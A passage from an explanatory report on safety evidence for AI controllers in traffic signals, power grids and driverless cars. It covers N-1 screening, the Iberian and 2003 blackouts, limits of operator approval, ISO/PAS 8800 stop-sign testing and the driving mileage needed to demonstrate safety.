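A more recent approach is to search for the traffic conditions in which a particular controller is dangerous. In *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) train a second AI to find patterns of demand that make the controller unsafe in simulation. They estimate the severity of possible crashes from indicators of danger and weight it by how often each pattern is likely to occur, based on more than 11 years of traffic counts. They then retrain the controller on the patterns where it did badly. In this preprint,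 they report that expected risk fell consistently, with a slight to modest loss of efficiency.

The weighting improves on a raw collision count, because a dangerous pattern that occurs every Friday deserves more attention than one that may never occur. But past traffic counts are a poor guide to demand after a stadium opens or a bridge closes. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) also identifies demand outside the training set as a main obstacle to deployment. The search covers only patterns of demand, so a city should test failed detectors and lost communications separately. The city should also repeat the whole search on the retrained controller.

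### Harms that break no rule

If the reward counts only vehicles, a controller that obeys every limit may still make pedestrians wait the full 90 seconds every time. The city should set a separate target for the average pedestrian wait, measured from the first press of the button. Developers can also change the objective. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive control that gives priority to pedestrians.

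A green can also end when some drivers are too close to stop without braking hard. The 3.3-second yellow suits a driver at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h, a driver needs 63 metres to stop but covers only 55 during the yellow. A driver at that speed who is between 55 and 63 metres away when the yellow appears must brake hard or enter on red. A learned controller that ends the main road's green 60 times an hour instead of 30 puts about twice as many drivers in this position, even if every yellow has the correct length. A detector further up the road can reduce the problem by letting the signal hold the green until that stretch is empty or the maximum green expires. Engineers should count hard braking and entries on red before and after installation.

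The controller may also push traffic into side streets. If it favours the main road, drivers on other approaches may cut through residential streets, and the junction's average delay would then fall partly because they have left. A simulator in which every vehicle follows a fixed route can't show this diversion. iMOVE Australia's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026) describes a simulation of 28 Melbourne junctions in which drivers can change their routes. Even after a test like this, a city should count vehicles on nearby streets before and after installation, because the simulated drivers' choices are assumptions.

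### What runs on real streets in 2026

Most signals still use fixed plans or lengthen a green when detectors register more vehicles. The University of Minnesota's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* notes that many American junctions have moved from fixed plans to detectors. Adaptive systems such as SCATS, which Melbourne uses, adjust timings continuously but follow rules that engineers wrote. AI is more common in supporting roles, such as recognising vehicles in camera images. Google's Green Light suggests timing changes that a city's engineers can accept or reject.

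The British company VivaCity had already reported trials of signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning at live junctions in Greater Manchester when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no one had ever deployed one. Their claim was too strong if it included trials. There seems to be no public count of junctions where a trained network now chooses the green signals. Zhang and colleagues describe the deployment of AI-driven adaptive signals as advancing rapidly, while *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* says that challenges remain before reinforcement learning is ready for the field. Both may be right, because "AI-driven" can refer to AI that interprets camera images, forecasts traffic or chooses the green signals. A buyer should ask which of these the product does and how long it has done it on real streets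 without supervision.

Fixed limits address only some of the obstacles Chen and colleagues described. They help a city verify compliance with standards, but they don't correct bad detector data, repair lost communications or make the controller treat all road users fairly. They also limit the damage if someone tampers with the data. False vehicle counts could lead the network to favour an empty road, but the limits on yellow time, all-red time and maximum wait would still apply. A limit that relies on a sensor, such as the longer crossing time for a slow walker, lacks this protection, so the cabinet should use the longer time whenever the sensor's data look doubtful.

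## Electricity grids: limiting authority where there is no simple safe state

A lift can stop between floors and a junction can flash red, but a grid has no such simple safe state, because switching it off causes the blackout that its operators are trying to prevent. Engineers who give a learned controller some authority over a grid therefore have to limit what it can command and check its commands against the state of the grid before they take effect.

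### Why a grid cannot simply stop

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts (MW) of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. Railways, traffic signals and telecommunications also failed. An outage in San Francisco in December 2025 similarly left driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic signals had lost power.

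Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that can start alone, or with a line from a neighbouring country, and reconnect customers in small steps so that generation and consumption stay equal. In Spain, attempts to restart from local power stations failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which then waited for supply from a neighbouring zone.

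Operators can choose a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. If generation suddenly falls short, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. In August 2019, a disturbance in Britain cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. That is much better than a national blackout, but it is not a safe state, because many customers still lose power.

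The fallback for a learned controller needs the same care. Suppose one company's program runs 500 batteries of 10 MW each, and every battery drops to zero output when the program crashes. The grid could then lose 5,000 MW at once, but continental Europe keeps fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. It would be better for each battery to hold its last output and then reduce it over several minutes. Since the last command may have been wrong, the grid operator should also cap the total capacity that any one program controls.

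### Who or what acts at each speed

All the conventional generators on a grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 or 60 cycles per second. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when there is too much generation. How quickly a disturbance develops determines which equipment and people respond to it.

| Time available | What acts | Where AI comes in | What can check the AI in time |
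|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to a tenth of a second | Protective relays | Mostly research, and analysis of faults afterwards | Only other automatic protection |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Automatic frequency and voltage control | Mostly research | Fixed limits on output and on its rate of change |
| Minutes to an hour | Control-room operators | Forecasts, sorting of alarms, suggested actions | The N-1 check and the operator |
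| Hours to days | Planners and electricity markets | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Conventional studies |

A learned relay would offer little benefit, because conventional relays are already fast enough. It could also leave a faulty line connected or disconnect a healthy one during a crisis. Frequency control is a more plausible use, since batteries can change their output within a second, but no person can approve each command at that speed. AI could help most in the control room, where there is time to check its proposals.

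### Screening a proposal with the N-1 rule

Grid operators already run an N-1 check, which tests whether the grid could lose any one major element and keep working. They can run the same check on an AI's proposal without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

Take two identical lines that run in parallel from a windy region to a city. Each can carry 100 MW continuously. An AI proposes to send 150 MW over them because the wind power is cheap. Each line would carry 75 MW, so nothing is overloaded. If lightning then disconnects one line, the flow on the other is:

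flow after the loss = flow already on the line + share transferred × flow on the lost line

With only two lines the share is 1, so if one fails, the other carries 75 + 75 = 150 MW, which is 50% above its rating. It heats up and sags, and its relay may disconnect it, which would cut off the city. The screen therefore rejects any proposal above 100 MW in total.

Metal takes time to heat, so engineers may give the line a short-term rating, such as 120 MW for 15 minutes. The limit for the proposal then rises to 120 MW, provided that operators can bring the flow back to 100 MW within 15 minutes. If the only spare generator in the city can add 1 MW a minute, they can reduce the flow by only 15 MW in that time, so the limit is 115 MW. A proposal from an AI that relies on the short-term rating should have to specify the corrective action as well as the flow.

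The result also depends on the rest of the network. If a third route takes 40% of the flow from the lost line, the surviving line carries 75 + 0.6 × 75 = 120 MW, which is within its short-term rating. If the third route is out for maintenance, the same proposal fails the check. The computer should repeat the check just before it carries out a command, because a proposal that passed ten minutes earlier may no longer be safe.

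On a grid with 5,000 major elements, each proposal needs 5,000 such calculations. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of possible uses, explains that computing time limits the scope of real-time security studies and that machine learning might allow broader ones. Machine learning would be useful for finding the most dangerous cases quickly. But if a learned model replaced the calculation, the screen could share the weaknesses of the AI it is meant to check, so the conventional calculation should still decide whether a proposal passes.

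### What the check misses

The calculation above covers only the power on each line and leaves out voltage, which was the central problem in Spain. Alternating current involves reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work but strongly affects the local voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it. If a region absorbs too little, the voltage rises.

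Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW halves its output, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises even though nothing has broken. According to Power Magazine, about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced its output in this way just before the blackout. If an AI had proposed the same reduction to relieve an overloaded line, the proposal would have passed a check that covered only line flows.

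A fuller N-1 study does calculate voltages, but someone has to give it the right limits. Spain let its main network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Some Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435, so a grid state could pass the study with no margin before those generators were allowed to disconnect. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) on the blackout from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, says that many protection settings diverged from the requirements. Some plants disconnected earlier than any study based on the rules would have predicted.

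An ordinary N-1 check compares the grid's steady state before the loss of a component with its steady state afterwards, and leaves out what happens in between. In the half hour before the 2025 blackout, the Iberian grid had two episodes in which power and voltage swung back and forth, one at 0.63 cycles per second and the other at 0.2. Finding such swings requires simulating how the grid changes from moment to moment, which takes much longer than an N-1 check.

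The check also does not cover several losses at once. A grid with 5,000 elements has about 12.5 million pairs, too many to study before every decision. The N-1 rule works because independent faults rarely coincide and operators usually have time to make the grid secure again after the first. Neither was true in Spain, where each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off the next. Shared software could also link failures, since one faulty update could make 500 batteries fail together.

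Finally, the check is only as reliable as its model of the grid. The panel found that small rooftop solar systems, which the operators could neither see nor control, were tripping as the voltage rose. In the North American blackout of August 2003, the Midwest regional coordinator's computer model was out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because it had the wrong status for a line that had tripped. If an AI and the check use the same faulty model, the AI will base its proposal on the model's mistake and the check will approve it.

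### What control rooms use now

Grid operators have mostly limited AI to an advisory role. At the time of its 2025 review, ERCOT used machine learning to forecast how much energy is stored in batteries and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average the results of several models and add a separate neural network for some extreme weather. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market data, because its existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

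In its review, ERCOT suggests that language models could one day recommend emergency actions to control-room operators, such as disconnecting customers, but warns that these models are not adapted to physical principles and that their reliability in critical applications is limited. Although such a recommendation would only be advice, an operator might have no time to question it in an emergency. ERCOT also faces more immediate obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete or scattered, few of its staff have training in machine learning, and security standards restrict its use of cloud computing.

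Other operators are similarly cautious. Engineers at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, conclude in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the potential is enormous but won't be realised overnight. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* selects five uses for closer study:

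- forecasting renewable output
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving overloaded lines

CIGRE also cites the example of financial markets, where heavy reliance on AI has raised fears that people will stop understanding the decisions they oversee.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's white paper of November 2024 on AI in real-time operations similarly treats AI as an aid to trained operators. In December 2025 American and Australian cyber-security agencies, with partners in several other countries, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. They advise keeping people responsible for safety and giving every AI system a way to fail safely, though failing safely is harder to arrange on a grid than in a factory.

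*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes three uses of generative AI that are moving from pilot to production, but a vendor's account is weak evidence of how well they work. Dej Knuckey, writing in the trade publication RTO Insider, wants the industry to define "reliable AI" before it deploys any, and fears that AI will bring random behaviour into systems built to be predictable. Many trained networks are deterministic, though, so the greater concern is how they respond to untested inputs.

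AI can advise a person who gives the command, which is decision support, or send its output straight to the equipment, which is closed-loop control. The clearest current examples of closed-loop control are on customers' premises. According to RAND, an American research organisation, AI now adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings automatically, and other programs delay appliances such as washing machines until demand is lower. There seems to be no published case of a transmission operator letting a trained neural network switch major lines without approval.

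More limited uses of AI may bring considerable benefits. A RAND study modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that AI heating controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting demand to other hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. A thermostat can also enforce simple temperature limits whatever the AI commands, so one building's controller can do little harm. A fault that switched the heating on or off in thousands of buildings at once would still be a problem for the grid.

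### Experiments on simulated grids

Researchers test more ambitious controllers in simulation. The French transmission operator RTE has run a series of competitions in which programs keep a simulated grid running, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna et al., 2023) compared a trained program with one that followed written rules. The researchers made the rule-based program prefer actions that would keep the grid stable even after the loss of a line (an N-1 test), and return the grid to its original layout when it could. These changes improved its performance by 27%, and much of the protection came from the N-1 test. The trained program did about as well as the improved rules but needed much less computing time.

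Newer proposals use AI agents, which are language models that plan several steps and operate software tools by themselves. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed such agents in power systems and three other fields and found the same gaps in all four: no safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring, and inadequate human oversight. They also point out that errors can build up from one step to the next. Even if a grid operator has approved an agent's whole plan, each step would therefore need a fresh N-1 check first, with the same kind of filter that a signal cabinet applies to each command.

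What happens when many operators use AI at once is harder to test. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, adapted an economic game. Some players generate electricity, and others buy it for groups of customers. Each wants the best payoff for itself, but everyone pays a penalty if total generation and consumption don't match. At each step the program picks one player at random, who may then change its output or demand. The player chooses among its options with this probability:

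chance of an option = e^(T × its payoff) / sum of e^(T × payoff) over all options

With a high T the player almost always takes the best option. With a lower T it makes more mistakes.

Tapia and colleagues gave the "AI-enabled" players one advantage at a time. These players either made decisions more often, lost communications less often, chose the best option more reliably, or considered every possible option while the others could only move a little from their current position. The researchers ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, with one to twelve AI-enabled players of each type.

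Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With few AI-enabled players, the total payoff rose steadily towards its best level, near zero. As their number grew, more runs fell towards a much worse and seemingly stable level of about −4.5 million. A player with every option available could occasionally make a very large mistake that the next player could not correct. The restricted players made only small mistakes, so they stabilised the system.

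The researchers then restricted the AI-enabled players to small moves as well. This prevented the slide, and the runs settled at about −970,000. That was far better than the bad state but far worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with only one or three AI-enabled players of each type. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited choice of moves might do better.

The model is an economic game without voltages or limits on individual lines, so RAND's public summary is too generous in calling it "a working power grid". It contains no trained AI, and "AI-enabled" only means having more options. The working paper has had no formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from, and in their version of it, where every player had all the options, some runs also ended up in the bad state. The experiment is evidence about large,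 sometimes mistaken moves by many independent players, whether or not software makes those moves.

Even so, evidence from a real grid supports the suggestion to limit the size of moves. ENTSO-E's panel found that some Spanish plants changed their output so fast that the effect was like switching equipment on or off, and it recommended smoothing such changes. A 100 MW battery limited to 10 MW a minute takes ten minutes to reach full output from zero, which gives everyone else time to react. The limit should not apply to the battery's automatic response to a falling frequency, which has to be fast.

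### When a person can catch the error

Most of these proposals rely on a person to approve what the AI suggests. Two blackouts, neither caused by AI, show what that person needs.

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14. The control room operators stopped receiving alarms but didn't realise that the software had failed. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighbouring operators telephoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's staff didn't grasp how serious they were. Another important line tripped at 16:06, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. A joint US-Canadian task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped could have prevented the cascade.

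The operators had about an hour after the first of these lines tripped, but they lacked correct information. Human approval of an AI's proposals would have failed in that control room for the same reason. The person approving a proposal needs at least some measurements that reach the screen by a different route from the AI's own data, and a visible sign that the alarm system is still running.

In Spain the problem was time.

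| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of swings in power and voltage, which operators in Spain and France bring under control |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
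| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The loss of synchronism came only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. They had to switch in the unconnected reactors by hand and ran out of time. The automatic schemes for disconnecting customers worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, not for rising voltage.

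The parties disagree about how much the reactors mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that they worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations were obliged to provide. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that, after the panel's findings, the operator insisted that it "did not fail". Bialek (2026) observes that the voltage rise was not unexpected, that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, and that few of them were in the south. On either account, the missing response would have needed to be automatic.

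The Spanish blackout is not an argument for AI control. The panel recommended switching reactors automatically and having generators respond to voltage directly, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes its solutions as already deployable. Even if the written defence plans failed because nobody had foreseen this kind of collapse, it was the first of its kind in Europe, so a learned controller would have had no real example to train on either. Its developers would have had to think of the scenario and simulate it, and engineers who had thought of it could have written a rule for it.

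People had a better chance to act before 12:32. According to pv magazine, operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A tool that showed this gap, whether or not it used machine learning, could have warned them while they still had minutes to act. Even then, requiring operators to approve an AI's actions would not have been enough. The operators ended the swings with agreed measures, including cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these also raised the voltage. If an AI had proposed the same steps, a competent operator would probably have approved them.

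Operator approval is also a limited safeguard when dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check each proposal properly, and 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. At 12 proposals an hour, the operator would see a dangerous one about every 83 hours, or once in ten eight-hour shifts, after a long run of sound ones. The N-1 screen has already removed the obvious errors, so those that remain are hard to spot on a display.

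A company can measure how often its operators catch bad proposals by putting known bad ones into simulator sessions. If they catch 30 out of 30, the formula used earlier for failure-free running lets the company claim with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1 in 10. At that rate, one dangerous proposal could get through every 830 hours, or about five weeks of continuous operation. Operators may also be more alert in a simulator than on a night shift. Human approval deserves some credit as a safeguard, but far less than a relay or a fixed limit.

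The sessions should also include urgent, correct proposals to measure how often operators reject them or answer too late, because doing nothing on a grid can be dangerous, as it was in Ohio. For commands that must take effect within seconds, operators should instead approve limits in advance, such as the largest change in output and the total capacity one program can control, and conventional equipment should enforce them.

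## Cars: gathering evidence when the AI itself must be safe

Lifts and traffic signals have simple devices, such as door contacts and conflict monitors, that detect danger directly. Cars have no comparable device for detecting a child stepping off a kerb. Any device that decides whether a car has to brake must recognise the child and judge where she is heading, which generally takes learned perception. A carmaker that removes the driver therefore has to show that the AI itself is safe, using evidence that ranges from the first written requirement to data on crashes on public roads.

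### What a separate layer can do in a car

Suppose a carmaker adds a simple radar that brakes for anything solid straight ahead. On a bend, that includes parked cars, so the car would brake hard with traffic close behind. If engineers make the radar ignore stationary objects, it also ignores a stopped lorry. Telling the parked cars from the lorry requires information about the shape of the road and what the objects are, so the system would depend on the learned software again.

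*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a separate monitor that uses written rules about speed and distance to check whether a car approaching a yellow light should stop or drive on. In simulation, the monitor reacted within 65 milliseconds, and the car broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. But the monitor depends on detecting which light applies to the car, and at less than 25 metres it had trouble telling neighbouring signals apart. A car at 30 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop comfortably, so a mistake at that range can still send it through a red light. Engineers can't verify this detection in full, as they can the monitor's rules.

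A separate layer is still worth having, although the carmaker can't base its whole safety claim on it. The layer can cap the car's speed, reject impossible steering commands and brake for some obstacles that the main system misses.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much safety evidence a car's AI needs depends on whether a person is still driving. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains the levels that matter here. At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching in specified conditions but must respond when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision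 in the conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere without a person, but none exists yet.

For Level 2, the evidence has to cover the driver as well as the software. Supervising a car that nearly always drives well is monotonous, and IIHS warns that drivers' attention fades and that many trust the system too much. A control-room operator who approves a long run of sound proposals faces the same problem, but the driver may have one second to react instead of five minutes.

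Crash figures for Level 2 cars are therefore weak evidence of how safe driverless cars are, because drivers prevent some of the crashes that the software would have caused, and inattentive drivers cause others. The rest of this section is about Level 4 cars.

### Defining the operating domain

ISO 34503 gives carmakers a standard structure for describing the operating domain, including roads, weather, light and traffic. In a worked example for BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) advises developers to refine the description in steps as they learn which conditions affect the network.

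The car must also be able to detect the conditions that define its operating domain. "No heavy fog" is of little use if the car can't measure fog, because it can't detect when it should stop driving. "Visibility of at least 100 metres" is better if the carmaker can show that the car estimates visibility correctly and, when the estimate falls below that, can stop somewhere safe, which excludes a live traffic lane.

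### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with parts and programs that malfunction. ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, deals with harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers usually call this concern the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It includes cases where a camera has no fault but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver sleeping behind the wheel of a Level 2 car.

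The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples are invented.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the scenario** | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera on a westbound street |
| **Engineers don't know the scenario** | Forty cyclists in costume ride past, and the car would give way correctly | A man carries a large mirror across the road, and the car sees only the reflected street |

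Carmakers can address the known unsafe scenarios with ordinary engineering, such as retraining the network, adding a different kind of sensor, or removing the westbound street from the operating domain at sunset. Engineers have to search for the unknown unsafe scenarios, and each one they find moves up a row in the table. They can't count the scenarios that remain in the bottom right corner, so they can only track how often new kinds of failure still appear and argue that the rest are rare enough.

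Outside testers can find serious weaknesses in a driving system without waiting for crashes on public roads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found several previously unknown unsafe scenarios. None of the large robotaxi fleets uses Autoware, so its crash rate is not evidence of how safe they are.

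### One stop sign through ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Hawkins applies it to one function, detecting stop signs with a camera and a neural network.

The work starts with the vehicle. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then work out how early it must see each one. In the example this leads to three safety requirements for the network:

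- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the camera frames in which one stands on the car's path within 80 metres.
- It must almost never report a stop sign that isn't there, since sudden braking invites a crash from behind.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80-metre requirement would need to change for a faster road. By the stopping formula used for yellow lights, a car braking gently on a wet road needs about 62 metres to stop at 50 km/h but 86 metres at 60 km/h.

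Developers can't train a network directly on a requirement such as "1.2 metres", so Hawkins converts the three requirements into one score from 0 to 1, the mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. A single score makes it easier to choose between networks, but two networks can both score 0.90 even if one misses more signs and the other makes more false detections. Someone therefore also has to check the chosen network against each original requirement.

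The next requirements are that the images resemble what the car's camera will see, show signs used on British roads, carry accurate labels, and cover every realistic combination of the six conditions. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads, and the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. This leaves a difference in position, because German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left.

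The last data requirement is the hardest because three or four grades for each condition make 1,728 combinations, some of them unrealistic. The collection averages about 1,200 images per kind of sign, or less than one real image per combination on average. Developers fill the gaps with artificial images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and heavy rain, and check random samples by eye. If they make the training and test images the same way, the network may do well on artificial rain but badly in real rain. Keeping a set of real rain images for the final test would show whether this has happened.

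People who did not develop the network assemble the test images, including hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The testers then add artificial haze until the network fails. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The carmaker still has to find out what real fog that level corresponds to, since it isn't a visibility in metres, and how the car will recognise that fog. Hawkins suggests that the result may lead engineers to limit how much fog the car is allowed to drive in.

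The residual error needs as much care as the test, because a per-frame error rate does not determine how many signs the network misses altogether. At 50 km/h, a camera taking ten frames a second gets about 58 frames of a sign over 80 metres. A network that missed 5% of frames independently would almost never miss all 58, but real misses tend to occur together, since a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also misses 5% of frames. If a car using that network passes 400 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it could drive through 20 of them. The per-frame figure therefore has to come with a limit on signs missed altogether, which is where the vehicle-level analysis started.

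### Simulation, test tracks and supervised driving

A car whose network detects signs, people and other cars well enough can still drive badly, so the carmaker has to test the whole car. A simulator can run a scene in which a child runs out from between parked cars ten thousand times, varying the speed, distance and light. A test track allows far fewer runs but uses real tyres, brakes and sensors. Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

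Simulation is useful only if the carmaker can show that the simulator is realistic in the ways that matter. Carmakers usually check this by running the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing the measurements, because a car can pass both tests even when the measurements differ greatly. In an invented example, a car that needs 46 metres to stop first detects a pedestrian dummy at 60 metres in the simulator, but at 48 metres on the track. It stops in time in both tests, with 14 metres to spare in the simulator and 2 on the track. A simulator that makes pedestrians this easy to detect would pass cars that hit people on a darker evening.

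Engineers should decide how far the simulator's results may differ from track results before comparing the two, and the comparison should include some track runs that were not used to tune the simulator. They also need to check separately how it models the sensors, the car's movement and the behaviour of other road users. A simulator that predicts braking distance on dry asphalt to within half a metre may still mispredict how radar behaves in rain, so its results count only for conditions in which engineers have checked it.

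The behaviour of other road users is the hardest part of a simulation to check. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each simulation with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but once the simulated car does something different, the remaining human driver might also have reacted differently, and no recording can show how.

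Supervised road tests have a related weakness, because when a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how developers analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether a crash would have followed without it. That judgement usually needs a simulator, so an unrealistic simulator can distort the road results as well.

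### Two crashes that testing had not prevented

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added that delay to reduce false alarms.

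When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided the collision in 17. This separate system could not have driven the car by itself, but it would probably have saved the pedestrian's life.

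The failure arose from how the software combined one frame with the next, and no part had broken. A test that scored each camera frame would have found little wrong, because the sensors did detect the pedestrian. Pedestrians cross roads away from crossings every day, so Uber's engineers should also have listed this scenario before the car drove at night.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly registered a side impact and had lost track of her, although her legs were visible to a camera. The software was designed to pull over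 after a minor collision.

Testing had covered the collision better than the fallback. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road, but it is safe only if the car has located everyone around it, which a lift's brake does not need to do. Carmakers therefore have to test how a car reaches its safe state as thoroughly as they test its normal driving, including with damaged sensors and with people where they should not be. Uber and Cruise both eventually closed their driverless programmes, and Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, consider the two crashes enough to have shut them down.

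### How many miles it takes

Driving on public roads tests everything at once, including scenarios nobody listed, but deaths are too rare for it to provide evidence quickly. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the failure-free formula (3 divided by the rate), driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

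Showing an improvement takes much longer, because the record has to separate two rates that are close together:

miles = new rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (human rate − new rate))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, the test requires 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it requires 5 billion, but has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. An improvement of 5% requires 215 billion miles, because the difference in rates is a quarter as large and the formula squares it.

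| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than humans, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Researchers compare injuries and crashes because this takes far fewer miles of driving than comparing deaths. They must then assume that a car which causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths.

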